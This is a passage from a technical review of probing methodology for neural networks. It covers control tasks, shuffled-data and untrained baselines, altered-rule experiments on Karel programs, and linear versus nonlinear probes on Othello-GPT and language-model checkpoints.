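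Adding trained activations to the five numbers raised the AUROC by 0.078. Adding random-weight activations lowered it by 0.053, probably because 10,240 extra features let the probe overfit 1,129 pairs. Sun and Kazakov attribute the full gap of 0.131 to training, but 0.053 of it comes from the random features lowering the score. The gain of 0.078 is a better estimate of how much the trained activations add beyond position. It falls to 0.041 when the baseline also includes tool names.

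Another way to control for position is to shuffle the real labels among examples at the same position, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Each position keeps its own success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can do well only by using information about position. If a probe trained on the real labels does better, the difference must come from other information.

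Position matters less in some tasks than in others. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), guessing from position alone gets 50% on parity (whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones) and 17.7% on tracking the order of three objects. The real probes scored at least 93.8% on these tasks, so position could explain little of their success. In Othello, the move number alone is enough to reach the frequency baseline's 61.8%.

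### A study of seven domains

In a small study from June 2026, one researcher combined untrained networks, shuffled training data and a position control. The researcher trained transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters on Othello games, Bach's music, routes through city streets, aircraft flights, products of permutations, mazes and web server logs. The study probed finished models rather than a series of checkpoints, so it measured how much training added, but not at what point in training.

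The starting hypothesis was that a network encodes a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. The table shows how much better a nonlinear probe performs on a trained network than on an untrained one, averaged over five random seeds.

| Domain | Feature | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | Board state | +0.344 |
| City streets | Location on a grid | +0.51 to +0.55 |
| Music | Chord | +0.089 |
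| Music | Beat within the bar | +0.006 |
| Permutations | Running product | +0.053 |
| Mazes | Starting cell | +0.152 |
| Web logs | Size of the first request | +0.168 |
| Web logs | Running count of large responses | +0.291 |

The Othello gain fits the hypothesis, although this network's top prediction was a legal move only 82.2% of the time. The gain isn't directly comparable with the results of Li and colleagues. Their nonlinear probe already classified about 74% of squares correctly when the network had random weights, so training the network could add at most about 26 points.

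The city result is the largest but has a simpler explanation. The researcher also transplanted activations from one route into another and measured how far the network's predictions shifted toward the first route. The total effect was 0.94, and about 0.74 of it was already present at the embedding table, which gives each token a fixed vector before any transformer layer runs. Training had probably moved the vectors of streets that often occur together closer to one another, so a probe could locate streets outside its own training set, which it could not do from random vectors.

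Language models show a similar pattern. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) predicted the coordinates of places from word vectors that don't change with context and reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for probes on Llama-2. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an $R^2$ of about 0.45 from the embeddings of Pythia-160M alone. Passing those embeddings through layers with random weights lowered the $R^2$ to about 0.38.

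For the mazes and the web logs, the researcher published numerical predictions before training the models, and both sets failed. The next step through a maze depends on the current cell and the goal, so the hypothesis implied a gain of at most 0.10 for the starting cell. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gain of 0.15. The researcher then revised the hypothesis to allow for attention copying input tokens forward whether or not they are useful.

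The revised version correctly predicted that the web-log networks would encode the size of the first request. It also predicted that they would not encode the running count of large responses, which a network has to compute and which the researcher judged unnecessary for predicting the next token. This second prediction failed, because the gain for the count was 0.29, above the limit of 0.10. The count grows along the sequence, so it is easier to predict from a network that encodes position more sharply. After seeing the result, the researcher therefore added two separate controls, testing the probe at a single fixed position and removing the part of the count that position could predict. Under the stricter control the gain fell to 0.22, which is still above the limit but suggests that position accounted for about a quarter of the original gain.

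### Why step zero is not enough

The untrained baseline did not account for that quarter because training sharpened the network's encoding of position. The same thing can happen early in a checkpoint sweep. At step zero the token vectors are random, and the first updates can make tokens and positions easier to decode before the network represents any world state.

In the trained Othello network, for example, Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy at the embeddings and 98.9% after the first layer's attention heads. A checkpoint that had learned only to track occupancy would score above step zero even if it could not compute which discs had flipped.

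One remedy is to recompute a simple baseline at every checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for word categories in 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. Its baseline probe receives only token features such as length, frequency and the size of the token's vector at that checkpoint. The study also compares each real score with 20 scores from shuffled labels. With no real signal, a score would exceed all 20 about 4.8% of the time. If the checkpoints were independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 32 checkpoints would be 79%, so the first checkpoint where it happens would be a poor estimate of when the signal appears.

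Shuffled training data gives a baseline that develops along with the network. A researcher trains a second network from the same initial weights on shuffled sequences, saves it at the same steps and fits the same kind of probe to both networks on real sequences. The quantity of interest is then

$$A_t^{\text{real}} - A_t^{\text{shuffled}}.$$

Researchers first used shuffled text to test whether language models need to learn word order during pretraining. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) found that models could learn most of the word-order information they needed for later tasks during fine-tuning. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) then showed that a linear model could recover word positions from a network trained on shuffled text about as well as from one trained on normal text. Without position encodings, recovery was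 close to random. A network trained on shuffled text can therefore carry position information, which makes it a better baseline than a network at step zero.

The kind of shuffling determines what the comparison removes. Shuffling moves within each Othello game would still leave one rule to learn, that no square appears twice. Tracking occupancy would help the network predict moves but tracking colour would not, so subtracting this network's score would help isolate colour. Shuffling moves across all games would break that rule too, so a gain over a network trained on those moves could come from occupancy alone. The choice made a difference for the flight data in the seven-domain study, where transplanting activations for the phase of flight had an effect of 0.47 in the network trained on real data, 0.31 after shuffling within flights and zero after shuffling across the corpus.

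Even at the same step, the two networks may not encode tokens and positions equally well. A network that only has to learn occupancy might do so sooner than one that is also learning colour, and its score would then be too high a baseline for the early checkpoints.

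## Experiments with control labels and altered rules

Unlike a shuffled-data baseline, which changes the network and keeps the labels, a control task uses the same network but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones that training would not have taught the network.

### Random tags for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. In the control task, each distinct word is randomly assigned one tag, according to the tags' real frequencies, and keeps it wherever it appears. If "run" is assigned the tag for prepositions, every "run" in the corpus is labelled as a preposition. A probe can score well only by recognising the word from the activations and memorising its tag. It can do no better than chance on words missing from its training set, so the highest achievable accuracy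 is a little below 100%.

A second control task is for dependency prediction, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The table gives accuracies on the first layer of ELMo, with 1,000 units in each of the probe's hidden layers unless stated otherwise.

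| Task and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The linear and large nonlinear tagging probes are almost equally accurate, but the linear one is nearly six times as selective. Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and removed much of its capacity to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably help.

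The large nonlinear probe also often mistagged words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural names, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe separately detected that the word is part of a name and that it looks plural, then combined the two cues itself.

Low selectivity means that a probe could have reached its score by memorising words, but it doesn't show that the probe did so. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which is a safe inference only if the control score depends on the probe alone.

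### When the control score moves

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that it does not. They compared ordinary probes with a method that trains no separate classifier. Instead, it learns a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, that steers the language model GPT-2 to output the tag itself. They tested both methods on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

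| Network and method | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| Trained, nonlinear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| Trained, prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 |
| Random, linear probe | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |
| Random, nonlinear probe | 47.9% | 45.7% | 2.2 |
| Random, prompting | 13.1% | 7.7% | 5.5 |

On real labels, prompting scored barely better on the random network than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns little by itself. Yet on the trained network it had the highest control score, which would make it the least selective of the three methods. These results seem to conflict because control accuracy also depends on the network. It dropped for every method when the weights were random, even though the control labels were just as arbitrary. A probe has to recognise a word before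 it can look up its label, and the network affects how easy that is.

Randomising the labels and randomising the representations gave opposite results for the prompting method on GPT-2. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) had argued in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that these two controls are equivalent.

Training can also lower the control score. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a control accuracy of 75.7% on an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors, compared with 71.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 65.2% on its second. The trained word vectors may explain why words were so easy to identify in this untrained network, since the random GPT-2 had none.

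In a checkpoint sweep, the change in selectivity since step zero is therefore the difference between two changes:

$$\mathrm{Sel}_t - \mathrm{Sel}_0 = \big(A_t^{\text{real}} - A_0^{\text{real}}\big) - \big(A_t^{\text{control}} - A_0^{\text{control}}\big).$$

Going from the untrained network to ELMo's second layer raises the linear probe's selectivity by 10.8 points. Only 0.3 of those points come from better tagging, and the other 10.5 come from a lower control score. Going from random to trained GPT-2 raises the nonlinear probe's selectivity by 22 points, because tagging accuracy rises by 46 points and control accuracy by 24. The change in selectivity overstates the gain in tagging accuracy in the first case and understates it by about half in the second.

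Real checkpoints show the same effect. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed checkpoints of the language models OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for a word's lexeme, its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Lexeme accuracy tended to fall during training while lexeme selectivity gradually rose, so control accuracy must have fallen faster. For grammatical features such as tense and number, accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly, but selectivity rose quickly over the first few, so most of that rise must also have come from a drop in control accuracy.

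From the selectivity curve alone, a reader would think that a lexeme representation was forming, but from the accuracy curve alone, that it was fading, so a sweep should plot real and control accuracy separately. Even then, lexemes are poorly suited to this control because the real task is itself close to a lookup from word to label. Lexeme selectivity stayed near zero in the finished models, which would happen even if the networks encoded word identity perfectly.

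Selectivity also depends on which control the researcher picks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports control scores and selectivities under two controls for the same Llama 3.1 8B probes, which had a mean AUROC of 0.836. Giving each position in the text one random label produced a control score of 0.615 and a selectivity of 0.221. Shuffling the real labels within each position produced a control score of 0.552 and a selectivity of 0.284.

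### Karel programs and the robot's hidden state

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) applied a different control throughout a training run. The network generated programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid containing obstacles and markers. The grid was eight by eight, and the programs used five commands: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. They had no loops or conditions, so each command produced exactly one new state.

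Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of grids, followed by a random program of six to ten commands that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. The intermediate grids, which are the world state here, never appeared in the text. The network was a transformer with 350 million parameters, trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for unseen grid pairs were correct.

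Every 4,000 steps, or about 5% of the run, Jin and Rinard had the current network write programs and recorded its activations before each command. They averaged these activations over the layers into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They then ran the same commands to find the robot's true state after each one. Fresh probes predicted three features of that state: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The reported score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. One probe was linear, one had a hidden layer of 256 units, and one had two hidden layers of 256 and 1,024 units.

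In the first half of the training run, the network generated repetitive programs, and about 10% of them were correct. In the third quarter, the programs became much more varied and the share of correct ones rose to 25%. In the last quarter, that share rose above 90%.

The probe scores, by contrast, were noisy and at times high in the first half of the run, reached their minimum in the third quarter, and then climbed steadily to 63.2% for the linear probe, 79.1% with one hidden layer and 82.3% with two. Over the second half, they rose nearly in line with the share of correct programs, with an $R^2$ of 0.904, 0.886 and 0.821 respectively.

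The early scores were high because the probes had an easy task. About 20% of the way through training, the network responded to every request with the same program, `pickMarker` nine times in a row. That command neither moves nor turns the robot, so the robot's position relative to the start was always zero, and a probe could predict it without using the activations. The scores could therefore have met an onset threshold when the network could barely write a correct program.

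### Changing the rules instead of the labels

The later rise could be misleading too, because the activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands. A strong enough probe could work out the robot's state from these. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis.

Random labels would not have tested whether the probe could simulate the robot on its own. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the probe can memorise a word's label because words recur. A robot's state depends on a whole sequence of commands, and if its labels are random, no procedure can derive them from the commands. A probe would fail on them even if it could easily simulate the real robot.

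*Refit the Probe* uses such a control on other state-tracking tasks, exchanging whole sequences of state labels between inputs. The control probes for parity averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, the same as guessing from position. A control curve like that would stay flat at every checkpoint, whatever the probe could compute.

The control labels needed to be wrong but just as computable as the real ones, so Jin and Rinard changed what the commands do:

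| Command in the program | "Flip" rules | "Adversarial" rules |
|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | unchanged | turn right |
| `putMarker` | unchanged | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | unchanged | turn left |

They kept the programs and the activations, and reran each program from the same starting grid under the new rules. This gave a new state after each command, and they trained a new probe of the same kind to predict it from the old activations. Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north, with no obstacles nearby:

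| Command | Original state | Flip state | Adversarial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | east, (0, 0) | west, (0, 0) | north, (0, 1) |
| `move` | east, (1, 0) | west, (−1, 0) | west, (0, 1) |
| `putMarker` | east, (1, 0) | west, (−1, 0) | south, (0, 1) |

If the activations hold only the starting grids and the commands, learning one set of rules should be about as easy for the probe as learning the other. If they already hold the robot's state under the original rules, the original labels should be easier to predict. At the end of training, they were:

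| Probe | Original | Flip | Gap | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 5.9 | 53.1% | 10.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 2.3 | 66.7% | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 1.7 | 76.1% | 6.2 |

Subtracting the flip score also removed the early signal. The difference was close to zero in the first half of the run and became clearly positive only around the last quarter, when the network learned to write correct programs. Jin and Rinard conclude that the early probes had learned both sets of rules equally well.

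For the program of nine `pickMarker` commands, the gap had to be about zero even if the network had represented the robot perfectly, because the flip rules leave that command unchanged and so the two sets of labels were identical. The subtraction shows that the early score was uninformative, but not that the network had no representation at that stage. With the adversarial rules, which do change `pickMarker`, the early gap was noisy and often negative.

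The probes could also predict states that the network had not reached yet. Two commands ahead, the largest probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for knowing the robot's current state and guessing that it would stay the same. One command ahead, the same guess scored 83.9%, while no probe scored above 79.2%, so the evidence that the network plans its programs is weak.

### When the network writes the probe's data

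The false early signal arose because the network generated the programs used to train and test its probes. Each checkpoint therefore had a different dataset, so the probe scores changed with the data as well as with the network. Recomputing the accuracy of the best constant guess on each checkpoint's data would have exposed the problem, because that guess always gets the position right for the `pickMarker` program.

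Less obvious changes in the data can also change the curve. As training went on, the network's programs became shorter on average than the random programs behind the same grids. Position is harder to decode later in a program, and the largest probe's accuracy on it fell from 93.3% after one command to 62.9% after eight. Shorter programs therefore give the probe easier labels on average, which can raise its score even if the representation stays the same.

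One solution is to feed every checkpoint the same programs. When Jin and Rinard used the random programs that produced the grids, the final scores were lower than with programs the network had written itself, and the difference grew as the network improved. With these labels, part of the difference is unavoidable, because each label describes the robot after a command the network has not yet read, and a random command is hard to predict. Moving the label back by one command would remove this problem. In Othello, a researcher can give every checkpoint the same held-out games and label the board after the last move read.

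### What the altered rules leave open

The flip gap shrank from 5.9 points to 1.7 as the probes grew stronger. Mirroring the robot's path is simple, so a strong probe can predict the flipped state either by interpreting the commands itself or by reading the true state and reflecting it. A perfect probe would score 100% on both sets of labels, so the gap would be zero whatever the network represented. A small gap from a strong probe is therefore weak evidence against a representation. Probe strength also affects onset dates, because with a three-point threshold only the linear probe's flip gap would count as positive at the end of training.

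A positive gap could also come from copied text. The network had read the "after" grids, which came from the original rules, so its activations could contain a copy of the robot's final state. That would help a probe predict the original states more than the flipped ones. Jin and Rinard tested this by replacing the "after" grids with empty ones and supplying the programs. For the state after the last command read, the linear probe's flip gap was 0.7 points, compared with 4.5 in the main experiment. The nonlinear probes' gaps were 0.3 and 0.1.

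The adversarial gaps remained after this change, at 9.1, 15.1 and 4.8 points. However, they might exist only because a probe has to account for more commands under the adversarial rules. Both marker commands turn the robot under those rules, while under the original rules they affect none of the three features.

In a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard name both problems in the first version of their study and work out when a gap is trustworthy. Let $a(P,Q)$ be a probe's accuracy on labels from rules $Q$ when the network learned from text produced under rules $P$. With true rules $M$ and altered rules $M'$, the quantity of interest is $a(M,M) - a(M',M)$, the accuracy lost if the network had learned from a world with altered rules. Measuring it directly would require a second network. The test with altered labels measures $a(M,M) - a(M,M')$ on a single network. Jin and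 Rinard require two conditions:

$$a(M',M') \ge a(M,M), \qquad a(M,M') \ge a(M',M).$$

Under the second condition, the measured gap cannot exceed the quantity of interest, so a positive gap implies a positive effect. The first condition gives the same guarantee with $M$ and $M'$ reversed. If the programs use all commands equally often, swapping the meanings of two commands satisfies both conditions by symmetry.

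For the new experiment, Jin and Rinard used random programs at every checkpoint, replaced the final grid with the starting one, and kept the marker commands unchanged. The altered rules rotated the meanings of `turnRight`, `turnLeft` and `move`. By the end of training, the gap was positive for all three kinds of probe, and simply swapping `move` and `turnLeft` gave almost the same result. This is better evidence than the original experiment that the network had learned something about the robot's state.

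The linear probe had the smallest gap here but the largest in the flip experiment, so stronger probes do not always leave smaller gaps. Higher raw accuracy did not mean a larger gap either. Probes with two hidden layers scored about 51% on states after six to ten commands, which the training text had shown as final grids, with a gap of about 15 points. On states after fewer or more commands, they scored about 58%, with a gap of about 7 points.

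When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, as in the flip rules, the gap fluctuated around zero. They attribute this to the similarity of the labels and argue that one positive result from a valid rule change is enough. Their argument is sound in principle, but a researcher who tries several rule changes has several chances of a false positive. The null result also suggests that much of the original flip gap came from the visible "after" grids.

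A combined score can hide which features the network represents. In the experiment with empty "after" grids, the linear probe's adversarial gap after two to five commands was 16 to 25 points for direction, 4 to 5 for position and at most 1 for obstacles, so the positive result is mostly about direction. Altered labels also cannot show whether the network uses the robot's state to choose its next command, because the test never changes the activations.

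The same approach could work for Othello, but the altered rule would have to be chosen carefully. Exchanging "mine" and "yours" would be useless because a linear probe could swap two of its outputs to match. Replaying the games with captures only along diagonals would produce a different board that a probe could still compute from the moves. Fewer discs would flip, so the altered board should be easier to compute. If probes still scored better on the real board, task difficulty would be hard to use as an explanation.

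## Experiments comparing linear and nonlinear probes

Jin and Rinard used three kinds of probe on the same activations and got gaps of different sizes. For Othello-GPT, whether researchers could read disc colour at all depended on whether they used a linear or a nonlinear probe.

### Three measurements of one network

Li et al., Nanda et al. and Garg all probed the same trained network. The table gives the accuracy at each study's best layer. Garg's study used separate games to choose that layer.

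| Labels and probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Mine/yours/empty, linear | – | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Mine/yours/empty, nonlinear | – | – | 98.5% |

With black/white labels, the nonlinear probe wins by 15 to 24 points. With mine/yours labels, it has nothing to add.

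Garg also tested how well a predictor could label the board without using the network or working out captures. Its inputs were the move number, the square's position, and whether, when and by which player the square had been played. Together these describe the board as it would look if discs never flipped. This predictor got 80% of squares right on the black/white labels. The linear black/white probe did worse, even though the predictor ignores the main rule of the game. The nonlinear black/white probe's accuracy was 45% of the way from that baseline to 100%. The linear mine/yours probe's accuracy was 92% of the way from its own, nearly identical baseline to 100%.

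### Colour as a product of two features

With values of ±1, the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is becomes a simple product. For an occupied square, let $r = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $r = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p = +1$ if Black is about to move and $p = -1$ if White is. Let $c = +1$ for a black disc and $c = -1$ for a white one. Then

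$$c = r\,p.$$

A disc that is "mine" on Black's turn is black, and so is a disc that is "yours" on White's turn.

Suppose the network encodes $r$ along a direction $u$ and $p$ along a different direction $v$, so that its activation is $h = ru + pv$ plus unrelated terms. Apart from those terms, a linear probe can compute only $\alpha r + \beta p + b$, for some numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $b$. Since $r^2 = p^2 = 1$, its average product with the colour is

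$$\mathbb{E}[c(\alpha r + \beta p + b)] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[p] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[r] + b\,\mathbb{E}[rp].$$

If the four combinations of $r$ and $p$ are equally common, all three averages on the right are zero. Then no choice of weights gives a score that correlates with colour, and a probe trained on log loss does best by giving black and white equal probability. A threshold placed by hand could still get three of the four combinations right. If the probe also identified every empty square, its accuracy on the whole board would be about 88%. The measured scores are well below this, which is consistent with a probe that is close to guessing the colours.

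A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units per square:

$$c = |r + p| - 1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(r+p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-r-p) - 1.$$

A linear probe can also succeed if the researcher fits one copy to Black's turns and another to White's. $p$ is constant within each group, so colour equals $r$ in one and $-r$ in the other. Splitting the data this way is an easy test for a hidden product whenever a researcher can guess one of the two factors.

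### "Never" or an early date

A checkpoint study of Othello-GPT that used a linear probe with black/white labels and a threshold of 90% would report that no board representation ever formed. With a nonlinear probe and enough data, the same study would report that one formed, probably at a checkpoint soon after the network began to encode which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent. The probe also needs turn parity to work out the discs' colors, but this is easy to get because it depends on whether the move number is odd or even, except after a pass. A linear probe with mine/yours labels should give a similar checkpoint to the nonlinear probe.

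A gap between linear and nonlinear probes can come from the choice of labels, as a gap of more than 20 points did in Othello-GPT. Researchers often treat such a gap as a property of the network. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, states that a significant gap would indicate a nonlinear representation.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose a definition that makes this dependence explicit. A feature $y$ has a linear representation at a given layer of a given network, over a given distribution of inputs, if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

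$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{loss}(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Applying this definition to each checkpoint gives an onset, the first checkpoint at which such a $W$ and $b$ exist. Black/white and mine/yours describe the same board, but they are different features with different onsets. When the board representation formed therefore depends on the choice of labels and the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

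### Curves over the same checkpoints

Few studies plot linear and nonlinear probes over the same checkpoints. Jin and Rinard did so for the state of the Karel robot, but there appears to be no published comparison of this kind for a board game.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) made a related comparison on the language model Pythia-410M, using alignment maps, which edit activations as well as read them. Such a map transforms an activation vector, replaces part of the result with the corresponding part from another input, and transforms it back. It scores well if the network's output then changes as a chosen algorithm predicts. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm computed whether the two names appeared in the same order both times.

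The network began to solve the task around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. A four-layer map scored nearly as well but dipped at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score later in training, and a linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained network. Depending on the map, the onset of the representation could therefore fall anywhere from step zero to the end of training. The eight-layer map's score can't show when the network learned the representation, because it was already almost perfect at step zero, before any learning. The linear map's score followed the network's own accuracy much more closely.

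A more powerful probe does not always score higher, however. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) compares three probes from epoch 0 onwards on image classifiers, including ResNet-18. The classifiers were trained on data in which some labels had been randomly changed. Such networks first learn the true classes and then memorise the wrong labels, so their accuracy on correctly labelled test images rises, peaks and falls. The probes were trained on the same corrupted labels and tested how much information about the true classes remained in the hidden layers.

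The nonlinear probe represents each class by a subspace of activations spanned by perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_k$. It picks the class with the largest $\sum_i (h \cdot q_i)^2$, which is quadratic in the activation $h$. The first of the two linear probes uses a single vector per class instead of a subspace and picks the class with the largest projection. The second is ordinary logistic regression, trained for 20 epochs.

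The single-vector probe often beat the quadratic one, but the quadratic probe was clearly better in the first two layers of ResNet-18, which have 16,384 dimensions each. At high levels of label corruption, the quadratic probe scored higher in these layers at epoch 0 than the network did at any point in training. In the first layer, its curve was then largely flat, so it had no onset.

The two linear probes also disagreed. With heavy corruption, the single-vector probe almost always did better than logistic regression late in training. In most of the networks, at least one layer's logistic regression curve fell along with the network's accuracy after the early peak, so a reader might conclude that the layer had lost information about the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that logistic regression did worse because it was trained to reproduce the corrupted labels, while the other two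 probes only summarise the geometry of each class. Describing a probe as "linear" therefore leaves out how it was fitted, which also affects the result.

### A case where the nonlinear probe adds little

The choice of probe made little difference in one experiment from *Refit the Probe*. Its networks read sequences containing two types of bracket. Some learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and others learned to predict the nesting depth or a two-class version of it. The probes then looked for the bracket type in all of them, on test cases where simple counts gave exactly 50%. The results for the third of four layers include these:

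| Network and training target | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, bracket type | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| Mamba, bracket type | 80.4% | 85.2% |
| Transformer, two-class depth | 56.0% | 52.5% |

Mamba is a recurrent alternative to the transformer. Both probes found the bracket type in networks that had to predict it and found little of it in the transformer that did not, so the linear probe probably did not miss a strong nonlinear code in that transformer. A wide enough nonlinear probe can copy any linear one, because $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, so the 3.5-point drop in the last row must come from the fitting rather than a lack of capacity.

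These comparisons used networks that had finished training. The study also plots the accuracy of linear probes during training, for one random seed. On parity, the accuracy of the probe on Mamba's last layer rose from below 60% to above 99% in about 1,500 training steps. This shows when parity became linearly decodable, but a nonlinear probe might have been able to combine partial results into the answer earlier.

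### The argument over linear probes

The main argument for linear probes is that they can do little computation of their own. A linear probe cannot multiply two features, so it can read their product only if an earlier step has computed it. The network can also easily use linearly encoded features, because its attention heads and MLPs begin by applying linear maps to the residual stream.

Linear probes also make it easier to trace where information comes from. The residual stream is the sum of the model components' outputs, so a linear probe's score can be split into one contribution per component. Nanda and colleagues used this to study how Othello-GPT recognises empty squares. When first-layer attention heads copy a played move, they write a vector nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86.

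*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter view. A sceptic could say that a network has not learned to represent the board if the board can be read only through an entangled nonlinear code. The sceptic could compare such a network to a climate model, which nobody would credit with understanding jet streams. On this view, an early date from a nonlinear probe shows only when the board became recoverable.

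Nonlinear probes are useful because a linear probe can miss information that is present in the network. Li and colleagues would have missed the board state if they had stopped at their linear results. Their nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones on the random network, so the probes were not simply computing the board state themselves.

Other codes are curved regardless of the labels. Lee and colleagues list studies that found circular codes for weekdays and months, spiral codes for numbers, and concentric codes for token position in a recurrent network. They also warn that researchers who never try nonlinear methods can't rule out that such methods would have found more.

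Linear probes can read some curved representations. If the seven days of the week are spaced around a circle, a linear probe can easily classify them by giving each day a weight vector that points towards it. It would fail if it had to output the day's number from 1 to 7, because the number jumps from 7 to 1 between Sunday and Monday. It would also fail if a property determined only the length of a vector that could point in any direction, because the average activation would be the same for every value of the property.

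Using a linear probe also does not guarantee a meaningful date. Kutluozen and colleagues showed that linear probes can be accurate on wide random networks. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), the median accuracy of linear probes over 164 language-model contrasts was 65.3% on the untrained network and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint. A linear probe could not distinguish the later checkpoints either.

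A linear probe with poorly chosen labels can therefore give a date that is too late or no date, while a nonlinear probe can give one that is too early.

### Regularization, sample size and training time

Settings that researchers often mention only in an appendix can also change when a feature seems to emerge during training. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) retrained a small video model that predicts how an agent moves through two rooms. In the training logs, probes for the agent's position had $R^2$ scores between 0.9305 and 0.9974. When Singh tested the same encoders with one procedure on identical frames, the scores differed by at most 0.0006. Applying a threshold of 0.95 to the logs would have separated encoders that were practically the same.

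Ridge regression, a common linear probe, shows how this can happen. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty $\lambda w^2$ on the weight. Suppose the target is an exact multiple of one activation component, which has mean zero and variance $s^2$. With $n$ training examples, the fitted weight is roughly the correct one multiplied by $ns^2/(ns^2+\lambda)$, and the probe's score is

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \left(\frac{\lambda}{ns^2 + \lambda}\right)^2.$$

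With $\lambda = 100$, this gives:

| Variance $s^2$ | $R^2$ with 1,000 examples | $R^2$ with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The component encodes the target perfectly in every row. If its variance grew from 0.01 to 1 during training, the curve from the smaller sample would show a convincing onset, while the curve from the larger sample would be flat from the start.

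Stopping the probe's training early has a similar effect. With gradient descent from zero on half the mean squared error and a learning rate of $\eta$, the shortfall in the weight after $m$ steps is $(1-\eta s^2)^m$ of the correct value, so

$$R^2 = 1 - (1-\eta s^2)^{2m}.$$

For $s^2 = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the score is 0.18 after 100 steps and 0.86 after 1,000. A fixed number of steps therefore favours checkpoints where the feature has a large variance. Stopping when the validation loss no longer improves is better, but it can end training too soon if a nonlinear probe's loss plateaus before the probe learns a product such as $rp$.

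Sample size can also affect one kind of probe more than another. Garg's Othello probes had only about 4,700 positions per square, so Garg treats their accuracies as lower bounds. The linear mine/yours probe scored 1 point lower than Nanda and colleagues' version, and the nonlinear black/white probe scored 9.5 points lower. The two studies differ in other ways, but a nonlinear probe that has to learn a product for each square plausibly needs more data. Garg's nonlinear probe scored 89.2%, which would miss the 90% threshold on the finished network, so its result would also be recorded as "never".

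### Reporting a family of probes

Reporting several probes of increasing capacity makes these effects visible. Let $F_1 \subset F_2 \subset \dots$ be probe families in which each larger one can copy every member of the smaller ones. With perfect fitting and unlimited data, the onset for a larger family can never be later:

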